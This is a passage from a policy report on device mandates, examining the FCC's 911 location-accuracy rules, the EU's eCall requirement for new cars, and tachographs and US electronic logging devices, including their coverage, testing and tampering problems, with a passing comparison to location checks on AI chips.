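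Even so, coverage grew quickly. The carriers that failed had reached 74% to 89% of their subscribers little more than four years after the first location-capable phones had to go on sale. By comparison, the V-chip was in fewer than half of American television sets seven years after its mandate took full effect. Much of the difference is surely because people replace phones more often than televisions, but the carriers also had a reason to speed up replacement that television makers lacked.

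Carriers had to deliver Phase II locations only to call centres that had asked for them, could use them and had a way to cover their own costs. The schedule for selling GPS phones applied regardless, so a caller could have a GPS phone in a county whose call centre wasn't ready to receive the caller's position.

### Apple and Google take over

GPS signals are weak indoors, and by 2014 most mobile calls came from inside buildings. The FCC (2015) therefore adopted targets that included indoor calls. Carriers had to locate callers within 50 metres or supply a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address plus details such as an apartment number. The share of calls that had to meet this target rose from 40% after two years to 80% after six.

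The main improvement came from companies that the rule didn't bind. Google and Apple built emergency location services into their phone software. These services combine GPS with other data, including signals from nearby Wi-Fi access points at known locations. Carriers used such hybrid methods for 17% of 911 calls in 2017 and about 80% in 2022, according to carriers' reports on six test cities cited in the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025).

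It's hard to say how much of this progress was due to the FCC. Smartphone apps can't explain the first GPS phones, because the 95% deadline passed 18 months before Apple sold its first iPhone. Later, maps and other commercial services gave Apple and Google their own reasons to improve location accuracy, which also helped emergency calls. The FCC's targets helped by giving carriers a reason to adopt the new methods and by allowing them to do so.

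Relying on these companies also has a drawback, because their priorities may not match what carriers need to comply. Verizon told the FCC that third parties have "their own business and policy priorities". In 2025 the FCC was still asking how to engage phone makers and software companies, or whether to impose requirements on them.

### Three metres up or down

Fire crews can't tell from a position on a map which floor to search. The carriers proposed a vertical accuracy of 5 metres for 80% of calls, but the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020) set a stricter target of 3 metres up or down for 80% of calls from capable phones. Carriers had to meet this target or provide dispatchable locations in the 25 largest markets by April 2021, in the 50 largest by April 2023 and nationwide by April 2025.

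This rule did less to force hardware changes than the 95% deadline had. A phone counts as capable only if it can measure height without new hardware. Carriers must install the software on new capable phones and offer it for existing ones, but they don't have to replace phones that can't use it. A carrier still complies if a customer declines the software or turns it off.

The carriers had planned to supply many addresses from a national database of Wi-Fi access points and other indoor beacons. They abandoned the database in February 2020 because of testing problems and a lack of outside participation. In 2023 and early 2024, only about 0.9% of mobile 911 calls came with a dispatchable location. The rule requires one whenever it is "technically feasible", a condition that is open to wide interpretation.

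AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon missed the April 2021 deadline. They had asked for a waiver two months earlier, partly because the pandemic had interrupted testing inside buildings. After an investigation, each agreed to pay $100,000 and got another year to meet the 3-metre target. They also had to immediately start sending whatever height estimates they had to call centres nationwide, almost four years before the national deadline. The FCC gave up a year of guaranteed accuracy in the largest cities in exchange for less reliable information everywhere much sooner, which seems reasonable. A fourth carrier, DISH, admitted that it had launched a new voice service in large markets in 2023 without vertical location, and also paid $100,000.

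The FCC can't follow real callers to check their locations, so carriers test location technologies in an independently run test bed. Testers make calls from known indoor positions in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. If a technology passes and a carrier certifies that it uses the technology as tested, the FCC presumes that the carrier complies.

In June 2022 the three carriers certified that they met the target, but they had averaged the test results, weighting each type of area by its share of actual 911 calls. Most of those calls come from suburbs. The following invented figures illustrate the effect.

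| Area | Share of 911 calls | Test calls within 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 5% | 55% |
| Urban | 20% | 72% |
| Suburban | 60% | 88% |
| Rural | 15% | 85% |
| Weighted average | | 83% |

The average comfortably meets the target even though the technology fails in the places with the most tall buildings, where height matters most. The county problem, which the FCC had dealt with in 2010, came back. Industry standards recommended weighting by calls, and that is defensible if the aim is to help the average caller. But it makes little sense for a vertical target, because a caller in a bungalow doesn't need to be located by height.

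The carriers also combined the results for Google's and Apple's systems, and the full reports are confidential. Public-safety organisations could see some of the reports, but only under agreements that restricted how they could use the information. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the systems work in a Manhattan tower.

### A number that operators couldn't use

The FCC told carriers to report height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. One commissioner objected that this gave operators no floor number and no height above the street. To get the height above ground, someone has to subtract the height of the terrain:

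height above ground = height above ellipsoid − terrain height.

If the phone is at 212 metres and the ground is at 197 metres, the caller is 15 metres up, or about five floors above the street at 3 metres per floor. An error of 3 metres would send the crew to the floor above or below. The ground height also depends on the phone's horizontal position. On a street with a 10% slope, a horizontal error of 50 metres changes the ground height by 5 metres, which is more than the vertical allowance.

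Carriers also don't have to meet both targets on the same call. If 20% of calls miss the horizontal target and a different 20% miss the vertical one, only 60% meet both. The National Emergency Number Association pointed out that a carrier can get a caller's floor right but place them in the building across the street.

In March 2025 the FCC proposed to fix several of these problems. Carriers would have to report height above ground, and each technology would have to meet the 3-metre target separately in all four types of area. Public-safety organisations would get the detailed test results within 30 days of asking. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, asked for stronger protection of the more precise data. The existing rules already require carriers to certify that they won't use the vertical data for non-911 purposes without consent, unless the law requires it. By 13 August 2026 none of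 the proposals had become part of the rules.

### Did the performance standard work?

The FCC set an accuracy target, so carriers could move from one method to the next without waiting for a new rule each time. The best argument for this approach is that nobody in 1996 could have specified the system carriers use today. A rule requiring timing equipment on cell towers might have led carriers to spend heavily on a method that GPS soon overtook, and a rule requiring GPS alone would have done little for indoor callers.

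That freedom had limits, because a regulator can delay a better technology even under a performance standard. In September 2024, T-Mobile asked the FCC for permission to use signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, to make its 911 locations more accurate and reliable. The FCC took 20 months to approve the request, until May 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FCC Says T-Mobile Can Use Galileo Alongside GPS*).

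The accuracy targets alone also probably didn't put GPS in phones. The 95% deadline did so most directly, and it was closer to a design standard because the FCC counted phones with a certain capability. The FCC could see from the count that Nextel was 21 points short. For the 3-metre target, it had to rely on averaged results from a test bed, and three years after the carriers certified compliance, it was proposing to change the test.

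Nearly everyone who calls 911 wants to be found, an advantage that a location check on AI chips would lack. The 911 tests could therefore ignore deliberate deception and measure only ordinary errors. The FCC still had to change its rules repeatedly to establish where those errors occurred and whom they affected.

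## How did the EU get an emergency call device into every new car?

Locating 911 callers precisely doesn't help a driver who is too unconscious to call. The European Union (EU) addressed this by requiring eCall, a system that makes the emergency call automatically. Since 31 March 2018, member states have approved new models of cars and vans only if they have it. The EU mandated eCall after trying for years to get carmakers, phone companies and governments to introduce it voluntarily.

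The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), in which the EU's executive weighed up a mandate, describes how an eCall works:

1. Sensors in the car detect a severe crash, much as they do for an airbag. An occupant can also press a button.
2. The device, dormant until then, joins an available mobile network and calls 112, the European emergency number. A marker known as the eCall flag tells the network where to route the call.
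3. The device sends a short message with the time, the car's position and direction of travel, its identification number and its type of fuel.
4. A voice channel opens between the car and the operator, who can read the message even if nobody in the car answers.

The device sends the message as sound within the voice call. ETSI, a European standards body, preferred this method to text messages because they were not guaranteed to arrive in time. But the method depended on how 2G and 3G networks carry calls, which later became a serious problem.

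eCall does not prevent crashes, but it should bring help sooner. A German study cited by the Commission found that it could cut rescue times in rural areas by almost half, saving around 10 minutes.

### Why nobody moved first

Carmakers began selling private emergency call systems in Europe in 1999. These contacted a private call centre, which passed real emergencies on to the public services. Volvo charged €1,580 for its system and BMW €820. More than ten years later, under 0.4% of vehicles in the EU had such a system. Renault, Ford, Opel and Daimler had closed their services, which could leave owners without a working emergency call system for the rest of the car's life.

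In 2004 an industry and government working group drew up a memorandum of understanding on a common public system. The plan was to offer eCall in all new vehicles by the end of 2009. Twenty of the 27 member states eventually signed the memorandum, as did more than 100 organisations, including ACEA, the European carmakers' association. But the European Commission found no significant progress by the 2009 deadline.

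Signing the memorandum did not change anyone's incentives, and the signatories waited for one another. Carmakers would offer eCall only as an option on some models until governments had upgraded their emergency call centres. Governments didn't want to pay for upgrades that would serve only a few expensive cars. The phone companies said they would support eCall if the other two groups did their part. American broadcasters, viewers and set makers had been in much the same position over UHF television.

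Some governments also doubted that the system was worth having. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, refused to sign because it could not show that the benefits of compulsory eCall would exceed the costs. France thought the private services on its market were sufficient and that an exclusive public system would be inefficient and expensive.

### What the Commission expected from a mandate

The 2011 assessment compared a mandate with continued voluntary deployment and with leaving eCall to private services. It assumed a mandate would start in 2015.

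| Forecast | Private services only | Voluntary deployment | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per car | €800 | €450 | €180 |
| Equipped vehicles in 2020 | 4.6 million | 7.4 million | 53.3 million |
| Equipped vehicles in 2033 | 39.3 million | 101.1 million | 271 million |
| Deaths avoided, 2013–2033 | 827 | 1,758 | 7,699 |
| Benefits per euro of cost | €0.29 | €0.68 | €1.74 |

The low price under a mandate came from mass production. Suppliers had quoted €50 to €60 for a device fitted in every car, and the European Commission multiplied this by up to three to cover the carmakers' other costs. The Commission's later *Interoperable EU-wide eCall* put the cost at under €100 per car.

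The case for a mandate over voluntary deployment depended heavily on this price difference. In the forecast, equipping a million cars prevented about the same number of deaths under either policy. But a voluntary device cost 2.5 times as much as a mandatory one, and the mandate's benefits per euro were about 2.6 times as high. If carmakers could have sold optional devices for €180, voluntary deployment would have looked about as good per euro, though it would still have reached far fewer people.

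The Commission also called the benefits "extremely difficult to estimate". Accident statistics recorded when somebody alerted the emergency services but not when the crash happened, so it didn't know how much time eCall would save. European Commission (2005) had reported an estimate that eCall would save up to 2,500 lives a year. The 2011 forecast was 747 lives saved in 2033, when practically every car would have eCall.

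Carmakers had mixed interests. ACEA, their trade association, took no position on compulsory eCall in the public consultation, but carmakers suggested leaving deployment to private initiative. Carmakers with their own services stood to lose the profit from emergency calls. Parts suppliers wanted a mandate because it would put the basic hardware for other connected services in every car.

### Approval as the point of control

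*Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) made eCall a condition of type approval, the certification a new model needs before sale. From 31 March 2018, national authorities could approve a new type of car only if it would call 112 automatically in a crash and also let occupants make the call manually. The device must also warn occupants if a critical fault prevents it from calling.

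An EU authority checks a car's design before sale and can refuse approval, so it doesn't have to persuade drivers to do anything. This avoids the trouble the FCC had when carriers had to get 95% of their customers to own a location-capable phone. Drivers don't have to set up eCall either, because the Regulation requires it to be on by default. The V-chip would have reached many more children if it had blocked violent programmes by default.

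The Regulation covers passenger cars and light vans (categories M1 and N1 in EU law). It exempts models built in small series and vehicles that, for technical reasons, cannot have a suitable crash trigger. It does not cover lorries, buses or motorcycles. The Commission had expected motorcyclists to benefit most, since after a crash they often lie unconscious out of sight of the road, but sensors could not yet detect motorcycle crashes reliably enough.

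A separate law required member states to equip their emergency call centres by 1 October 2017, six months before the carmakers' deadline, so carmakers and governments no longer had to guess whether the other side would act. For the phone networks, the Commission only recommended that governments make sure operators had introduced the eCall flag by the end of 2014.

The EU also allowed the private services that France had defended. A car may have a private service in addition to the public system, but the owner must be free to choose the public system, and the car must call 112 if the private service fails.

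### A location device that may not track

A mandatory device with a satellite receiver and a mobile connection could have let someone track every new car in Europe. The Regulation prohibits constant tracking and allows the system's memory to hold only the car's last three locations, which show the direction of travel. Nobody outside the system may access these data before an eCall. Afterwards, the emergency services may use personal data only to handle the emergency and must then delete them.

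Carmakers must also prevent any exchange of personal data between eCall and private services in the same car. Member states must penalise violations of these rules and false test results.

These limits apply only to eCall, so a carmaker may still run a separate tracking service with the owner's explicit consent. The 2011 assessment assumed that carmakers would build more connected services around eCall hardware, including stolen-vehicle tracking. A car could therefore have a commercial device that records all its movements, even though its eCall device keeps almost no record of them.

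### The cost of exempting existing models

The 2018 rule required eCall only in car models approved after the deadline. The European Union encouraged carmakers to add it to models approved earlier, but let them keep selling those models without it so that they did not have to redesign cars in the middle of a production run.

The exemption greatly slowed the start. About 3 million cars with eCall had been sold in the EU by the end of March 2020, according to an estimate quoted in *eCall an update* by CEPT, the European association of telecoms regulators. The Commission had expected about 7 million by the end of a mandate's second year, not counting private systems. If sales matched the 2011 assessment's assumption of 16 million new vehicles a year, or 32 million in the mandate's first two years, fewer than one in ten new vehicles had eCall.

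To see why the gap exists, suppose carmakers replace each model after eight years and spread the launches evenly. An eighth of sales then switches to approved eCall models each year. After two years, a quarter of the new cars being sold have eCall, but only an eighth of all cars sold over those two years do, or 4 million out of 32 million, which is close to what happened.

After eight years, every new car in the example has the device, but half of the 128 million cars sold by then lack it. Just as many cars would have had the device by that point if the EU had required eCall in all new cars but started four years later. In general, applying a rule only to new types delays coverage by about half a model's life. This adds to the long wait for owners to replace their old cars, which the coverage formula describes. CEPT puts the replacement rate at only about 5% of vehicles a year.

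Coverage later picked up, at least in the United Kingdom, which kept the requirement after leaving the EU. Highways News' *New research finds eCall in over 99.5% of new cars* reports that 31% of British cars and vans have eCall and that more than half of cars should have it by July 2028. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) also puts the share at nearly a third, about seven years into the mandate. The Commission's forecast implied slightly under 30% of EU vehicles after seven years. Britain has therefore roughly kept to the expected pace, but it started three years later than planned. The Commission had forecast that about half of EU vehicles would have eCall by 2025.

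### Many calls, few emergencies

Only 15% of the eCalls that 15 countries received in 2024 concerned real emergencies (53,682 of 356,746), according to the European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU*.

Most false alarms come from the manual button. The RAC Foundation found that occupants made more than 85% of Britain's eCalls in 2024 by hand, and that about three quarters of those were false alarms. The problem was foreseeable, since the 2011 assessment reported that about 90% of manual calls through private services were false, compared with about 30% of automatic ones. It attributed the false manual calls partly to drivers using the button to get breakdown assistance they had paid for, and expressed hope that public education would help.

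False calls have not overwhelmed the emergency services. The other 303,000 calls in 2024 were equivalent to about 55 per country per day, and call centres also handle many false calls from ordinary phones. According to the European Commission's *The effectiveness of the implementation of the single European emergency number '112'* (2024), the highest national share of false calls among all emergency calls was 72%, in Portugal. But eCalls will become more common as old cars disappear. The Commission expected around 5.5 million a year once every passenger car had the device. If 85% of those were false, operators would have to handle almost 4.7 million false eCalls a year.

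We also can't tell from call counts whether eCall saves lives. An ambulance might have arrived just as quickly because a passing driver phoned, or the victim might have survived a longer wait. The Regulation required the Commission to evaluate the system's achievements, including its coverage, by 31 March 2021. More than three years after that deadline, 5GAA (2024), an association of car and telecoms companies, was still calling for basic data on what proportion of crashed vehicles had eCall, how many crashes produced a call, and how well the system worked in practice.

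The forecast of 7,699 lives saved therefore remains unconfirmed. eCall data could help test it, because every message includes the time. Researchers could compare the time of an automatic call with that of the first ordinary call about the same crash, provided the call centres kept both times without personal data. This would at least measure the minutes saved, a figure the Commission did not have in 2011.

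### When the network goes first

The eCall devices that carmakers had to fit from 2018 used 2G and 3G networks, which set up a dedicated circuit for each voice call. The car sends its data message over that circuit. 4G and 5G networks send everything, including speech, in packets, so they need a different kind of eCall.

Mobile operators plan to phase out 2G and 3G gradually in all member states between 2025 and 2030, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024) acknowledges. The Commission's answer was to change the standards in stages:

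| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Authorities may no longer refuse 4G/5G eCall when a carmaker asks for approval |
| 1 January 2026 | New types need 4G/5G eCall |
| 1 January 2027 | New cars of types approved after 31 March 2018 need it too |

The EU is using a stronger method for the 2027 step than it did in 2018. Each new car comes with a certificate of conformity, which confirms that the car matches the approved design. The owner needs this certificate to register the car. Authorities will treat the certificates of cars with the old eCall as invalid, so carmakers have to update models that are already in production. The EU could have done the same when it introduced eCall, which would have avoided the slow start but cost carmakers more. Models approved before the original deadline are still exempt.

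Carmakers' main concern was the short lead time of about 20 months between the publication of the new rules and the 2026 deadline. The European Commission replied that later dates would allow the sale of cars whose eCall would stop working soon after registration. It also required existing emergency call centres to handle the new calls from 1 January 2026.

The technical details were still changing in 2025. In an act adopted that July, the Commission updated the 4G/5G standards and postponed mandatory use of the new versions until 1 January 2027, according to IGARR's summary, *EU* (2025). The act also introduces tests of the backup power supply, which the device needs if a crash cuts off the car's main battery.

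The mandate depended on particular networks because type approval required specific technical standards, and those standards assumed 2G or 3G. The FCC's accuracy targets for 911 calls had left the technology open, but eCall also had to work across countries. A Finnish call centre has to be able to read a message from a Portuguese car, which is hard to arrange without a common standard. The EU's mistake was to update the standards so late. The Commission gained the power to do so in 2015 but did not use it for 4G and 5G until 2024.

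### Cars already sold

The new rules do not require anyone to upgrade cars already on the road. Shutdowns of the old networks could disable eCall in millions of vehicles that rely on them. 3G4G's *Next Generation eCall Finally Moves to 4G and 5G* (2026), from a telecoms blog, traces this concern back to at least 2022. Once the last suitable network in a country closes, an old eCall device cannot place a call there, even if the device itself still works.

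The newest of these cars will lose the most years of eCall. At CEPT's replacement rate of 5% a year, a vehicle stays on the road for about 20 years on average. A car registered in December 2026 with the old device could still be in use in 2046, but it might have eCall for only its first three or four years, compared with up to twelve for a car bought in April 2018.

Governments could make operators keep one old network running. 5GAA opposes this because 4G and 5G need the radio frequencies and use less energy, while the old networks are less secure and suppliers are expected to stop supporting them. These are good reasons, but 5GAA represents the companies that would have to pay for old networks or new devices. If they pay for neither, drivers would lose the eCall service they paid for in the price of their cars.

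The other obvious solution is to replace the devices, but somebody has to pay for that. The United States faced a similar choice with old telephone switches under its wiretap law and spent over $450 million on software licences, many of which carriers were slow to activate. Upgrading a car would probably be harder, because the owner has to bring it to a garage and may not know that eCall has stopped working.

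## Do mandated recorders work when the people recorded want to defeat them?

The tachograph is an EU-mandated device that records how long the driver of a lorry or coach has been at the wheel. In 2024 or 2025, owners whose vehicles cross borders had to replace the tachographs already installed in them with a new version. A driver or haulier can make money from a false tachograph record, whereas hardly anyone gains by disabling eCall.

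Tired drivers cause crashes, so the law limits driving hours. EU rules generally allow nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. American truckers may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Many are paid by the mile, according to FreightWaves. One hidden extra hour at 60 miles an hour is worth about $140 before fuel and other costs, at the average rate of $2.34 a mile that FreightWaves quoted about five years after the US mandate began.

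European hauliers have a similar incentive. Staff account for 30 to 40% of their operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), so a firm that gets more hours out of each driver can undercut its competitors. Because the employer may gain as much from a false record as the driver does, the employer is a poor choice of supervisor.

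### From paper discs to smart tachographs

Older tachographs trace the driver's activity on a waxed paper disc. Vehicles registered since 1 May 2006 have needed a digital one, which works as follows:

1. A sensor at the gearbox measures the vehicle's movement and sends encrypted signals to a recording unit in the cab, with which it is paired.
2. The driver inserts a personal smart card. The unit stores periods of driving, other work and rest on the card and in its own memory.
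3. When someone copies the records, a digital signature goes with them. This is a code computed with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the records afterwards.
4. Inspectors read the records at the roadside or at the haulier's premises.

The signature protects a record only after the unit has made it. If the unit receives false information about the vehicle's movement or the driver's identity, it will sign a false record.

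Drivers had written on the paper disc where their working day started and ended, but with the digital unit they had to enter only the country. This made it harder for inspectors to compare the recorded driving with the actual journey.

Since 15 June 2019, new vehicles have had a "smart" tachograph with a satellite receiver, whose data can be checked against the motion sensor's. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires the unit to save the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A second version, in new vehicles since 21 August 2023, also saves border crossings and the places where the vehicle loads or unloads. The Regulation prohibits permanent storage of any other positions.

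Smart tachographs can also send a short report to officers at the roadside while the lorry is moving. The report includes warning signs such as the latest attempted security breach or a conflict in the motion data. Officers may use it to decide which lorries to stop, but they can't fine anyone based on the report alone. They must delete it within three hours unless it indicates possible manipulation or misuse.

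### Testing the makers and the workshops

Before a tachograph goes on sale, a recognised body must certify its security. A national authority certifies that it functions properly, and a single laboratory under the Commission's responsibility certifies that it works with other units and cards. The maker must also notify the authority before changing the hardware or software.

Makers must keep testing their products for weaknesses at least every two years. The certification body also runs its own tests, but these only have to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known vulnerabilities. That standard resembles the one the FCC set for the broadcast flag, and it is modest for a device whose owners may be willing to pay an expert to defeat it.

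A dishonest installer can undermine even a well-designed tachograph, so only approved workshops, fitters and vehicle makers may install or repair one. They seal the vulnerable connections. Workshops inspect the tachograph at least every two years, checking the seals and looking for signs of manipulation.

In 2011 the European Commission reported problems with tachograph workshops and seals. When authorities chose workshops for digital tachographs, they had tried to exclude those with a history of fraud. By one estimate, these were about 30% of the workshops that had handled paper-disc models. Some hauliers had their own workshops and so could, in effect, inspect themselves. The quality of seals varied widely because the EU had set no minimum standard, and some were fragile and easy to forge.

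The 2014 Regulation requires member states to audit every workshop's procedures at least every two years. They must also carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops a year, so an average workshop can expect one every ten years. States must take measures against conflicts of interest, but the Regulation doesn't forbid hauliers to own workshops.

### How much manipulation is there?

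Official counts of tachograph manipulation differ widely. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from the European traffic police network ROADPOL, reported it in about one lorry in 640 during a campaign in October 2020. British authorities had earlier reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20% of their roadside checks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) contains the latest EU-wide figures.

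| Source and period | Finding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2007–2008 | About 300,000 offences in 9 million roadside checks (3%) | Misuse or manipulation of tachographs |
| British authorities, reported in 2011 | 10–20% of roadside checks | Fraud or manipulation |
| ROADPOL, October 2020 | 321 cases in 206,304 lorries (0.16%) | Detected manipulation |
| European Commission, 2021–2022 | 12% of 3.03 million offences, or about 364,000 | Faulty, misused or manipulated equipment |

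Part of the gap comes from what each authority counted and which lorries it stopped. Inspectors who choose suspicious vehicles will find more offences than those who stop lorries at random. Inspection quality also affects the figures. The Commission cited a study that described Britain's 258 inspectors as well trained and fully equipped, while some other countries let untrained officers check digital tachographs. Britain's high figure may partly reflect better detection.

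We also can't tell from these counts whether each new tachograph reduced cheating. ROADPOL found that manipulation clearly increased between October 2020 and February 2021, but a rise in detected cases could mean more fraud or better policing. According to the European Parliament, an earlier Commission report also found an increase and gave it as a reason to introduce the more tamper-resistant smart tachograph quickly.

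### Replacing recorders already in use

The smart tachograph would have spread slowly if only new vehicles had to have it. The EU therefore also required hauliers to retrofit vehicles already in use if they operated outside their country of registration.

| Vehicle in cross-border use | Deadline for the second smart version |
|---|---|
| Has a paper-disc or older digital tachograph | 31 December 2024 |
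| Has the first smart version | 18 August 2025 |
| Van or light lorry over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods for hire | 1 July 2026 |

In March 2024 the European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2* estimated that several hundred thousand vehicles would need new tachographs by each of the first two deadlines. Owners already had to take their vehicles to a workshop every two years for a tachograph inspection, and the Commission calculated that almost 80% of vehicles wouldn't need an extra visit if the tachograph was replaced at the same time. But concern was growing that owners were letting these inspections pass without replacing it. In December 2024 the Commission recommended that states impose no penalties until the end of February 2025 (Busworld's *Two months grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (2024)).

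This arrangement would be difficult to copy for eCall. Hauliers regularly visit an approved workshop for tachograph inspections, and many hold a transport licence they could lose, but neither applies to private motorists. The EU also limited the tachograph duty to vehicles that cross borders, so a lorry that stays in its own country can generally keep its old device until it breaks.

The retrofit was still expensive for those it covered. FleetPoint's *Tachograph rules change* reports that operators have put the cost at several thousand pounds per vehicle, including installation and lost working time. Some had to replace tachographs that were only two years old.

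Many also got a device with one of its main protections switched off. The second version can check that satellite signals are genuine, but the satellite service it needs for this became operational only on 24 July 2025, according to the Irish Road Safety Authority's *Smart tachograph 2*. That was almost seven months after the first retrofit deadline and less than four weeks before the second. Owners of vehicles already in service don't have to activate the check, but new vehicles have needed it since 24 December 2025.

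Until 2026, hauliers could avoid the driving-hours rules by using vans, because the rules applied only to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The extension to lighter vehicles that year covers only international transport for hire, and may exempt a firm carrying its own goods if driving isn't the driver's main activity.

### Two American lawsuits

In 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American truck safety, tried to require electronic recorders for carriers with a record of serious violations of limits on driving hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents many small operators, sued. An existing law required the agency to ensure that carriers did not use such recorders to harass drivers. For example, a dispatcher who can see that a tired driver has two legal hours left might press him to keep driving. In 2011 the federal appeals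 court in Chicago struck down the rule because the agency had not addressed harassment.

Congress then ordered a general mandate in a statute that President Obama signed on 6 July 2012, according to the California Highway Patrol's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. FMCSA had drafted a broader rule in 2011, but its *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014) replaced and considerably expanded that draft. The agency had researchers interview drivers at truck stops and survey carriers online about harassment. FMCSA reported that the evidence did not support blaming electronic logging for harassment. This research could have missed drivers who had left the industry because of harassment.

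FMCSA issued the final rule in December 2015, and OOIDA sued again, arguing that the agency had defined harassment too narrowly and that the mandate violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In 2016 the same court upheld the rule. It accepted FMCSA's treatment of harassment and found electronic recording reasonable in an industry as closely regulated as trucking. The judges also said that because Congress had ordered the mandate, FMCSA didn't have to justify it with a cost-benefit analysis.

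Privacy advocates could still argue that other industries differ from trucking. The federal government has limited interstate truckers' hours since the 1930s, and *'Data Driven' Review*, about a book on the surveillance of truckers, notes that drivers, employers and customers have circumvented those limits for just as long. The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to a business without trucking's history of inspection.

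### Makers that certified themselves

Electronic logging devices connect to a truck's engine and record driving time automatically. Most long-distance truckers have needed one since 18 December 2017, though carriers could keep using some older recorders until 2019. Trucks with engines made before 2000 are exempt.

The American rule has no equivalent of Europe's independent security certificate. Each vendor tests its own device and certifies online that it meets the specifications, and FMCSA then adds it to a public list. Heavy Duty Trucking, citing the consultant Brandon Wiseman, reports that the agency historically did not test the devices, inspect the hardware or verify the vendors' claims before listing them.

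This system let dishonest carriers choose a dishonest vendor. Some vendors phoned carriers to offer help with cheating, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. In 2026 FMCSA removed another 12 devices from its list. Two shared an address and ownership with a device at the centre of cheating allegations against a 200-truck fleet (Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*). Drivers at that fleet had said in sworn declarations that an on-demand service edited their logs to give them extra hours.

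Removing a device also causes trouble for carriers that bought it in good faith. In a removal with a deadline of 1 March 2026, FMCSA gave them up to 60 days to buy a replacement. Until they had one, they had to use logging software or paper logs, which the mandate was supposed to replace.

It isn't clear how many devices FMCSA removed in 2025. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reported 25 removals, while Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counted 62 new entries on the list of revoked devices. The larger number may include products that vendors withdrew themselves. The complete list contained hundreds of devices.

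On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced that it would review applications before listing a device. California Trucking Association's *FMCSA Streamlines Vetting Process for Electronic Logging Devices Used by Truckers* (2025) describes this initial review as the first part of the new process. The agency wanted to stop vendors from re-registering revoked devices, but it gave no timeline. Trucksafe and Transport Topics report that it did not require independent certification, which Canada requires and American industry groups want.

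Independent certification can leave buyers with fewer suppliers. Ireland's Road Safety Authority listed only two makers with approval for the second version of the smart tachograph, and supplies were short when it became mandatory for new vehicles in 2023. Ireland temporarily let owners register vehicles fitted with the previous version for domestic use. American carriers had many more products to choose from, but they had to trust vendors' word that the products met the requirements.

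### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

The US Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether these benefits had appeared, using data from millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

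The researchers compared small carriers and independent drivers with large carriers. Many large carriers had adopted electronic logs before the mandate, so it changed less for them. In its simplest form, this comparison estimates

effect of the mandate = change at small carriers − change at large carriers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that speeding violations rose from 5 to 6 per 100 inspections at small carriers and from 4 to 4.3 at large ones. The method would subtract the rise of 0.3 at large carriers from the rise of 1 at small ones and attribute the remaining 0.7 per 100 to the mandate. The subtraction removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as bad weather.

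The most serious violations of the hours rules fell by about 36% soon after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate and by more than 50% once FMCSA enforced it strictly, according to MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. But unsafe driving at small carriers increased relative to large ones, and the number of crashes at small carriers did not fall (FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*).

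Scott and colleagues explain this with a theory from criminology called offence displacement, in which people who can no longer break one rule break another instead. A driver who used to drive 12 hours a day at 60 miles an hour, hiding the last hour, covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, he has to average about 65 miles an hour. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that the increase in speeding suggested drivers were rushing to finish within the legal window. He warned that mandatory speed limiters could also have side effects, such as angry motorists stuck behind slow trucks.

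These findings have several limitations. The comparison assumes that small and large carriers would have changed in the same way without the mandate, but 2018 was a busy year for freight, and independent drivers may have responded by hurrying more. The inspected trucks also aren't a random sample. And inspectors often find hours violations by reading the logs, so a driver whose vendor has edited his log well counts as compliant.

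That last problem could mean that compliance improved less than it appeared to. But speeding rose, which suggests that much of the improvement was real, since a driver who can still falsify his hours has less need to rush.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that the first version of the study found no measurable effect, but the University of Arkansas later said the mandate may have contributed to an increase in crashes. American trucks have well over 100,000 recordable crashes a year, so the predicted reduction was less than 2%. A study with only about nine months of data after the mandate could easily miss an effect that small.

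FreightWaves saw no sign of the forecast improvement in crash figures after five years, and OOIDA told FMCSA that it lacked data showing any safety benefit (The Truth About Cars' *Truckers Suggest Electronic Data Logging Hasn’t Made for Safer Roads*). But national totals can't show whether the recorders affected safety, because they also depend on freight volume, how other motorists drive and other changes on the roads.

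### What testing, seals and inspections can do

Independent certification is most useful against dishonest makers. Some customers will pay for a recorder that helps them cheat, and some makers will sell them one if makers can vouch for their own products. But a certificate covers the device only as it was when tested. In 2011 the Commission found that tachograph law had no way to keep up with advances in code-breaking. Certification also can't stop drivers from misusing their cards, which police and inspection networks blamed for about 40% of tachograph fraud.

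A determined person can always break a seal, so seals can only show the next inspector that somebody may have interfered with the equipment. They are little use if the workshop that applied them takes part in the fraud or if the driver can easily get convincing copies.

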